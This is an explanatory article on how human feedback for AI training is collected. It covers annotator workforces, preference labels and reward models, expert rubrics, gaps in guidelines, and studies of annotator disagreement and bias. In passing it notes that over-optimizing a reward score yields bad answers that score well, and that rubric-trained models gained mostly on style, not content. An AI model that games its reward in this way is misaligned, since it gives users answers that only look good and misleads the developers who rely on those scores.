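# Annotator norms and label consistency in human feedback for AI training

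## How human feedback is collected and who gives it

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. Most of these people are paid for the work. They compare answers, score them, correct them or write better ones. They may be called raters, labelers, taskers or AI trainers, but researchers mostly call them annotators. Annotators work from a written guideline that sets out what to reward and what to penalise. No guideline covers every answer a model might produce, so annotators have to decide some cases for themselves, and a model trained on their labels learns those decisions too. Understanding what a model has learned therefore requires knowing how consistently annotators decide such cases, and why.

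The best-known use of these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that computes a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to earn more of it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as the variant that learns from human feedback instead of a hand-written rule. This is useful for tasks like answering a stranger's question, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on narrow language tasks such as summarising, and by 2022 on general assistants.

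### One label, from prompt to model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and is still a useful guide to the basic process. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the model produces two responses. Response A is short and reassuring. Response B is longer, mentions a possible interaction and suggests asking a pharmacist. An annotator reads both, consults the guideline and picks B. That choice is a preference label, a record of which response the annotator judged better.

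Annotators do not write the prompts or know who did. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from its customers, and the company asked its annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, use their best judgement, and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. For each response, they also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response gave harmful advice.

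To save time, OpenAI showed each annotator between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a dataset can hold many more comparisons than rankings. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the dataset as separate data points made a reward model overfit. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one annotator each.

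On many commercial projects the work next goes to a reviewer, a worker who checks, scores or returns what other annotators have done. After that the label joins the others in training a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Developers usually tie that number to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

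P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. If the reward model scores B two points above A, the label "B is better" gives a penalty of about 0.13; if it scores A two points above B, the same label gives about 2.13. Because only the difference between scores matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the answers its annotators had written averaged a score of zero.

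In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty when the language model drifts far from its starting version, because optimizing too hard for the score produces bad answers that score well. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The annotators' judgement influenced those answers only through the reward model, which had generalised from rankings on about 33,000 other prompts. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, omit the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of preference labels.

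### The assumption of one stable preference

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of how annotators choose. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, each response has a fixed hidden worth, the annotator perceives that worth with some random error, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Disagreement between annotators is useful in this model because it indicates how far apart two responses are in worth, whereas choices made without error would reveal only which is better. An even split means the responses are close in worth, and near-unanimity means the gap is large.

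Treating preference labels as noisy samples assumes that there is a single stable preference behind them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that, under this assumption, the average of enough labels approaches that preference, provided that individual errors average to zero. If conditions push many annotators in the same direction, collecting more labels only measures that bias more precisely, and the reward model learns it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress during annotation has this effect. They have not yet tested this on annotators, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

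Kaufmann and colleagues cite older psychological research that gives another reason for doubt. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answers vary with how they are asked and over time. Researchers can adjust the formula by giving each annotator a reliability coefficient, which allows some people to be noisier than others but still assigns everyone the same underlying scores.

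It is also unclear whose preference should be the target. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three answers. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community finds acceptable. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. The choice determines what counts as a mistake. Testing annotators against answers the designers fixed in advance makes sense if annotators are extending the designers' judgement, but much less sense if they represent a divided public.

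InstructGPT looks mostly like the first of these. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions, chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model was aligned to their own preferences as well as the annotators'.

### Who the annotators are

Three kinds of workforce supply most of this labour, though the borders between them are loose.

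On an open crowd platform such as Amazon's long-standing Mechanical Turk, a client posts small tasks and anyone who meets the entry conditions can take them. Larger annotation companies run their own versions with more screening. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a gig worker for one of these companies, among tens of thousands worldwide, recalls being called a "freelancer" but treated in many ways like an employee. OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Anthropic reports using "data work platforms" to engage workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas.

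Outsourced raters are employees of contractors. Google's raters are the best-documented case. Michigan Public (2023) reported that subcontractors employ them while Google gives them their assignments directly. In the version of NPR's report that KQED carried, a Google spokesperson said that suppliers manage all the terms of employment. Appen and Telus have supplied raters for Google's products, and AFP reports that another subcontractor, GlobalLogic, helps train Google's Gemini models.

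Companies do not always use ratings of a model's output to train it. After a change in the rules for people rating Gemini's answers drew criticism, Google said in a statement quoted by Android Authority that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are useful in aggregate. Google similarly says that it uses its Search raters' responses to evaluate changes, not to rank results. The word "directly" still allows for indirect influence. If a company uses ratings to decide which version of a system to release, they affect what users get without going through a reward model. The same people may also do both kinds of work. OpenAI's annotators produced training comparisons and judged the finished models, putting helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator's complaint about a rating rule is therefore evidence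 about the rating work, but not necessarily about training data.

The third group consists of experts whom firms recruit for their professional background. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, is the most prominent of these firms. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff review the result. The company told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar middlemen, supplying lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. These experts are also usually contractors, on projects that last weeks or months, and their work is insecure despite high hourly pay.

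Whether annotators develop shared habits probably depends mostly on how much contact they have with each other. Someone who works alone on a crowd platform has little chance to learn how others decide hard cases, while experts on a Mercor project may share a Slack channel with several hundred colleagues.

### What each link in the chain knows

Large laboratories usually pay a vendor to recruit annotators and reviewers, sometimes through further suppliers, rather than dealing with annotators individually. The American union CWA calls this arrangement "fissured and opaque". The chain was short for InstructGPT. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could talk to the annotators, who could ask the people who had written the instructions about puzzling cases.

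凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers along the supply chain. One of them, Katya, joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria. Each finished task went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". Contracts forbid workers who learn the client's name from sharing it, even with colleagues. Projects have code names, and workers who discuss a project on public forums sometimes invent a second one, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

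The laboratory knows what the labels are for and how the guideline is meant to be read. The vendor knows the client and the workers, and on some projects has software that records the workers' activity second by second. The annotator has the task, the guideline and whatever colleagues and reviewers pass on. In Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. For an annotator who cannot reach the client, the reviewer is in effect the authority on what the guideline means. The secrecy suggests that many reviewers don't know much more about the laboratory's intentions than the people they check, but that is an inference.

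Information is also lost on the way back from annotators to researchers. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to researchers typically include the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the annotator. They usually omit workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Outsiders learn even less about the annotators themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Meta had described how it tested Llama 2 annotators on their grasp of the guidelines, but had not given their number or demographics. It was unclear whether the tests applied to those who supplied preference labels.

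### The move to expert-written rubrics

A preference label reduces everything an annotator noticed to one bit. During 2025 and 2026, laboratories also spent growing sums on rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A feature in 凤凰网 traces the demand to a worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis, so the laboratories began paying professionals to write rubrics for this kind of work.

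Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, a judge decides whether the response meets it, and the score is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these verdicts, unlike a pairwise label, show which parts of an answer were right or wrong, and that developers can still recover a preference between two answers by comparing their totals. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the sum also hides information. For example, a rubric for the ibuprofen question might give five points for naming the interaction, three for advising the user to consult a pharmacist and two for plain language. An answer that only names the interaction would score five, and so would one that misses the interaction but meets the other two criteria.

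Another model often judges the responses. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated about seven criteria for each of 402 prompts, and a Gemini model applied them to produce the reward. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact stayed unmet.

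Much of the human work in this arrangement now involves rubrics. Some of the workers in the feature write rubrics, others grade them, and others apply them to chatbot answers or write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. Preference labels also remain in use, as Anthropic's system card shows. An expert who writes a criterion for a prompt affects the score of every answer the model gives to that prompt during training, while an annotator who prefers B to A settles only one comparison. The expert also works from a guideline on how to write criteria, and the criteria themselves need interpreting. If one asks for an answer that "explains the risk clearly", the next person or model has to decide what counts as clear.

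## What a guideline leaves undecided, and how far better drafting helps

Guidelines, like rubric criteria, need interpreting. An unsettled case is an item whose answer the guideline does not determine, even when read carefully. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such cases arise whenever general principles are used. "Avoid harm" does not determine which features of a situation matter, or how much the principle weighs against others, so an annotator has to interpret it before applying it. Nobody can tell from the resulting label which consideration decided the matter.

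### Five kinds of gap

Guidelines fail to settle cases in at least five ways. One is vagueness, where a word has clear instances but no sharp boundary. "Harmful" clearly applies to instructions for poisoning a neighbour and not to a bread recipe, but a very strict diet plan for a healthy adult lies somewhere between. Another is ambiguity, where the wording has two distinct readings, each of which may be precise. "Toy dog" can mean a plaything or a small breed such as the Chihuahua, and an annotator who picks the wrong meaning will mislabel a whole class of pictures, including the easy ones.

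A guideline may also leave out a criterion the annotator needs. If it covers only accuracy and safety, the annotator can't use it to choose between two accurate, safe answers, one in bullet points and the other in paragraphs. Two criteria may each be clear enough but conflict when applied to the same pair of responses. Finally, the annotator may lack a fact about the user. Whether a reassuring answer about ibuprofen is good advice may depend on whether the user has kidney disease.

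A vague word in a guideline needs a boundary or some examples, an ambiguous word needs a definition, a case the guideline doesn't cover needs a new rule, and conflicting rules need an order of priority. Redrafting can't supply a missing fact about the user, although the drafters can specify what annotators should assume.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) distinguishes difficult cases from those the instructions leave undecided. An expert can settle a difficult case, such as whether a proof is valid, but would be as unsure as anyone else if the instructions did not determine the answer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) makes a related distinction for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labels may differ because the sentences are ambiguous, because the guideline has gaps, or because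 annotators differ in knowledge and habits. Clearer instructions mainly fix the gaps. Jayaweera and Dorr add that researchers have no established way to tell these sources apart in the labels, so any count of them depends on someone's reading of the items.

### Why rules have margins

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why written rules leave some cases undecided. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which he used in a 1958 debate that *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, which falls within what Hart called its core. Outside the core is a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart mentions bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates, which share some features with cars and lack others. He used the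 term "open texture" for this tendency of general words to leave doubtful cases.

Hart argued that even careful drafting leaves cases undecided, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has chosen quiet over cars, but has not yet chosen between quiet and a child's electric toy car. Making that choice will make the rule's aim more definite. A developer who wants "harmless" answers may likewise never have thought about a novelist who asks how a character would forge a prescription, so there may be no correct answer for an annotator who gets that prompt to guess.

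Hart's opponent in the debate, Lon Fuller, doubted that even the core was settled. In Schauer's account, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the ban on vehicles covers it without knowing what the ban is for. Annotators can meet the same problem. Under OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, threatening language counted as harmful. If a user wants a translation of a threatening letter they received, a faithful translation will contain threats, but most people would still think it the better answer. An annotator needs some idea of the rule's purpose to reach that conclusion, and that is hard to form when the vendor withholds even the client's name.

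### Two guidelines under test

OpenAI published long excerpts from its InstructGPT instructions in 2022. In the final evaluations, labelers were usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They were to prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem to belong to a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. The ibuprofen question is medical, so the exception does not apply, and the answer that mentions the interaction wins. A question about how much coffee to drink before a marathon is harder to place, because it concerns health but few people would call the answer medical advice. OpenAI's list of domains ends in "etc.", so it does not settle whether such a question counts as high stakes.

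OpenAI's separate instructions for rating toxic text are ambiguous about how to score continuity, meaning how plausibly an output carries on the text before it. They first describe continuity as a score from 0 to 2, then define it on a scale from 1 to 7, and later give 2 as the score of a plausible continuation. On the seven-point scale, 2 is close to the worst score.

Annotators also had trouble when they lacked facts. OpenAI acknowledged that they might misread what a user wanted because they saw only the prompt. Earlier in the project, it had asked them whether an output was potentially harmful. It dropped that question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

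Annotators may not notice gaps like these. All 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but people who fill a gap without hesitation would also agree that the instructions were clear, even if each filled it differently.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for clients, is much shorter. Annotators rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and explain any trade-offs they made. The order could be strict or only indicate relative weight. If it is strict, harmlessness matters only when two outputs tie on the other criteria, so annotators have few trade-offs to make. If it indicates weight, a serious harm can outweigh a small gain in helpfulness. Suppose a user asks for a diet to lose ten kilos in two weeks, and one response supplies it while the other proposes a slower plan.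 The crash diet wins under a strict order because it follows the instructions better, but it probably loses if the criteria are weighted. Mercor's example of a trade-off, in which an accurate but somewhat harmful answer beats a less accurate, less harmful one, fits both readings.

The template's three definitions also leave out length, format and tone. One of its workflows largely removes the problem of missing facts, because annotators write the prompts themselves and so know what the user wanted, but their prompts may not resemble those of ordinary users.

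### Rules or standards

For each point in a guideline, drafters can choose between a precise rule, such as "Reject any answer over 300 words", and a broad standard, such as "prefer an answer of suitable length". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two in law. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply because people must work out what they require in each case. If that holds for annotation, rules should cost less overall on large projects where the same kind of case recurs. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question. A word limit can be a single number or a long list of different limits for poems, code and legal summaries.

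Hart thought that rules work best where one feature of a case nearly always outweighs the rest. Killing is such a feature, so lawmakers can ban it and list a few exceptions. The right precaution against an accident depends on circumstances, so the law requires reasonable care and courts decide afterwards what that meant in each case. A labeling guideline can similarly include a rule against answers that break off mid-sentence, because they are bad in almost any context. Helpfulness depends more on the context, so a guideline has to leave more of that judgment to annotators.

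In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) has annotators check for incomplete words and otherwise choose whichever answer they "personally find more useful". An honest annotator can hardly get that last standard wrong, but two annotators can both follow it perfectly and still disagree. For an early dataset, Anthropic similarly let crowd workers largely decide for themselves what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant, according to a statement quoted by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

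### What annotators disagree about

Buyl and colleagues estimated how often a list of principles would decide the cases in that dataset and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of human safety preferences. They took 21 principles from a project in which Anthropic consulted the public, and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each principle. They classed a pair as consensus if at least one principle supported one response and none supported the other, as conflict if principles supported different responses, and as indifference if no principle supported either. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

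Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that is too harsh on the annotators, who had not worked from these principles. GPT-4o was used to judge which response each principle favoured, so the percentages measure how often annotators' choices differed from GPT-4o's reading of one plausible list of principles.

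In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who chose a response and marked it as significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

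The researchers then read a random sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
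| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. A task can also have two valid readings. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the server's qualities, while the other began to act as one.

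Most disputes over style seem to come from silence or vagueness in the guideline, disputes over the meaning of a prompt from missing facts about the user, and many disputes over refusals from conflict between helpfulness and safety. Errors don't fit these categories, since a false statement is false under any guideline and the annotator has to spot it. These matches are inferred, because Zhang and colleagues classified causes of disagreement, not gaps in instructions. Identifying the causes also takes judgement. When three of the researchers coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

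Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error, although standard reward models treat it as noise. This complicates the case for better drafting, because a word limit in the guideline would make annotators agree about the necklace answers, but users would still differ over how much they want to read.

### Sending workers to look for gaps

People who write instructions have trouble finding the gaps in them, because they already know what they meant. Pradhan and colleagues therefore had workers on Mechanical Turk look for the gaps before labelling began. The task was to say whether an image contained a dog. In the first stage, workers searched the web for images that the instruction did not settle, and gave each a short tag explaining the problem. In the second, the client marked some of these cases as "yes" or "no". In the third, workers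 could see the client's decisions as they labelled images.

Some of the discoveries surprised the researchers, who were acting as the client. They learned that "toy dog" also refers to small breeds only when a worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with that tag. Another worker sent a photograph of the reality television star Dog the Bounty Hunter, which looked like spam until they recognised him.

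Pradhan and colleagues tested the method on six versions of the task, each with its own definition of what counted, using 40 images and nine workers for each form of the instructions. Averaged over the six versions, accuracy was 72% with no examples and 78% with random ones. It rose to 86% when workers saw images of ambiguous cases, and to 89% when they saw only the tags. Images and tags together did no better than tags alone. The gains were largest where the client wanted something unexpected. Accuracy rose from 48% to 82% when "fake dog" meant an animal that people mistake for a dog, but it was already 93% without help when "toy dog" meant a children's toy.

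Workers also generalised. In a version where toys did not count as dogs, those who saw robot dogs marked "no" learned to reject stuffed toys without seeing an example of one. Accuracy on stuffed toys was 100% with the tags, against 22% with random examples. Accuracy on wolves and foxes, which counted as dogs in that version, was only 74% even with the tags. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling the species apart. Hiring more people would not have replaced the clarifications, because with random examples the majority of nine workers tended to be wrong about the ambiguous images in two of the six versions.

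The experiment used yes-or-no questions for which the client had an answer in mind, and it shows that a few well-chosen cases convey such an answer efficiently. When the task is to choose between two essays, the client may have no settled view to convey. Searching for ambiguous cases could still help by forcing the client to decide, but nobody in this experiment had to make that kind of decision.

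### Rewriting rules for AI raters

Models also rate responses using written rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models interpret such rules. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules beginning "Your response must", then had five open-weight models judge whether responses complied in real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was over 85%. The models generally favoured broad readings, but how strongly depended on the model and the rule, so the choice of AI rater partly determines how a rule is interpreted.

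One remedy was to tell the models how to read. On the five rules that divided the panel most, and a test set of 5,000 conversations, He and colleagues tried twelve interpretive instructions modelled on those of American courts. One called for a narrow reading close to the text, for example, and another for a broad reading guided by purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of raters who judge that a response complies, the entropy of a yes-or-no verdict is

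H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no interpretive instruction. Many of the twelve interpretive instructions lowered entropy for a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The result fits Hart's view that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they are general rules that also need interpreting.

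The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model judged compliance under each of the twelve instructions, to simulate twelve interpreters, while another revised the rules' wording to make the verdicts agree more. He et al. did this for the five rules on which the simulated interpreters differed most, and tested the results on the same 5,000 conversations. For scale, an eleven-to-one split in the verdicts gives an entropy of 0.41.

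| Original duty, in brief | Revised duty, in brief | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and related rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
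| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to oppose torture with a prohibition on condoning it. A reply about cooking pasta does nothing to oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly does not condone torture. Some of the added consistency probably comes from requiring less. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions found no substantial change in meaning in those that He and colleagues selected, but the researchers acknowledge that denouncing torture is a different requirement from not endorsing it.

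The two rules about humanity are more puzzling because the new wording looks about as vague as the old to a human reader, yet the model's verdicts almost stopped varying. A change that makes one model more consistent across twelve prompts may not do the same for twelve people, who bring different experience to the text and may not read all of it. He et al. did not test this by having people apply the old and new rules and comparing their labels. They also caution that consistent verdicts can still miss what a rule's author intended. The evidence is more direct for AI raters, whose level of agreement changes with both the wording of the rules and the instructions for interpreting them. A developer who neglects these gets the chosen model's default reading.

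### The cost of another rule

A sceptic can accept these gains and still object that every new rule has its own borderline cases. OpenAI's exception for helpful answers settles some conflicts between criteria, but annotators then have to decide what counts as "much" more helpful, "slightly" less truthful or "high stakes". Buyl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for lists of principles. Adding principles leaves fewer cases where none of them favours either answer, but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles more specific can reduce conflict, but may leave more cases that none of them covers.

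A precise guideline can also produce bad answers. Under a 300-word limit, annotators would mark down a complete tenancy agreement even if the user had requested one. Hart warned that rigid definitions settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what those cases involve.

Longer instructions also give annotators more to misread, though there is little evidence on this because neither Pradhan and colleagues nor He and colleagues set out to test the effect of length. One result from the dog experiment suggests that clarifications can mislead. On a group of ambiguous images for which workers had seen no matching example, accuracy was 89% with the instruction alone and 80% with the tags. With so few workers, the difference could be due to chance.

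Drafting is still worth the effort when the new areas of ambiguity are smaller or rarer than the old ones, as they evidently were in most of the dog-labelling tasks. But there is always more to specify. OpenAI gave its annotators an order of priorities, an exception to it, a rule for ties and a test for borderline cases, and then told them to use their best judgement.

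## How annotators decide cases the guideline does not settle

An annotator whose instructions end in "use your best judgement" still has to choose a response. Some people extend the pattern in the guideline's examples. Some save effort, or go by easily visible features such as length and a confident tone. Others draw on what they know from their own lives, or try to guess what the client would pick. One person may do several of these at once, and someone with no settled preference may construct one on the spot. Researchers have studied how people use visible features and personal knowledge when judging model outputs. The evidence on examples and effort-saving comes mostly from other tasks, mainly writing test questions, so applying it to preference labels is an inference.

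### Copying the examples

An example shows something the client has already accepted, so imitating it is a fairly safe way to handle a case the rules don't mention. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this habit in 14 datasets that test how well language models read and reason. Crowd workers had written the questions from instructions that contained an average of about eight examples. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common wording in the examples, such as "How long did", and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. It appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions. In some cases, the wording was more common in the questions than in the examples. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a phrase refers to, "What is the name" opened about 36% of the examples and 59% of the questions.

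Some of this overlap could come from the task, since questions about how long events last often begin with "how long" anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions from ten participants, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 38% of the duration questions without examples and 68% with them. For the Quoref task, the share of questions with "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The sample is very small, but both effects are large.

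Writing a question leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two answers does. Chiang and Lee (2022) studied a task closer to labelling in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. Mechanical Turk workers saw a film review or a commonsense question together with the correct answer, and marked the words that supported it. One version of the instructions did not define "support". Another added four worked examples, which marked either the bare minimum of words or whole phrases. A third told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

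Workers followed the examples. Those whose examples highlighted whole phrases marked significantly more of the text than those whose examples highlighted single words. But the examples did not increase agreement among workers, while the explicit test did on some of the data. A likely reason is that an example shows a result without the rule behind it, so each worker has to guess which features to copy. The examples in the dog-labelling experiment worked better, perhaps because they were borderline cases that the client had decided.

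Preference projects use examples too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues taught annotators to pick the happier or more vivid continuation of a story, partly through about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. They acknowledged that the written instructions therefore did not completely define the task. If the winning answers in such a set all happened to use bullet points, annotators might well conclude that the client likes bullet points, although neither Parmar and colleagues nor Chiang and Lee tested this.

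### Saving effort

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for satisficing and other mental shortcuts among 73 Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers were told to make the questions challenging but decided for themselves when a question was challenging enough.

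The researchers recorded working time and keystrokes, and treated low values as signs of satisficing. They also looked for signs that workers used whatever came to mind first. A worker might list the correct answer first among the options, having just thought of it, or take it from the first or last sentence of the passage. The researchers counted reusing wording from one's earlier questions or copying from the passage as another kind of shortcut.

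Each of these signs alone is weak evidence that a worker took shortcuts, because a fast worker may simply be good at the job. Malaviya and colleagues therefore gave workers cognitive reflection tests, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among the 49 workers tested, scores correlated moderately with the signs, and most strongly with a measure that combined them.

Workers who showed more signs of taking shortcuts wrote questions that models could more often answer from partial information, for instance without seeing the passage. A model trained on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined measure of these signs answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Neither the length of a passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted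 shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts depend more on the worker than on the item or on tiredness.

In preference labelling, an annotator comparing two 800-word answers might similarly read only the openings, or stop looking for faults once one answer seems acceptable. Malaviya and colleagues studied only question writing, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Length, fluency and confidence

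Checking whether a statement is true can take several minutes, but readers notice its tone at once. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how this difference affects people's judgements of model outputs. In their first experiment, crowd workers read 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most written by four language models. The instructions let one group score each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

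The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's contents lowered it much less. Scores also rose with length until repetition became a problem.

In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made the models sound cautious or authoritative, or use simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

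| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported more than half as many errors as Hosking and colleagues did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in assertive ones. The guideline told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many seem to have relied on a confident tone instead. The researchers concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, but their bias could explain the pattern only if it varied with the tone of the answer.

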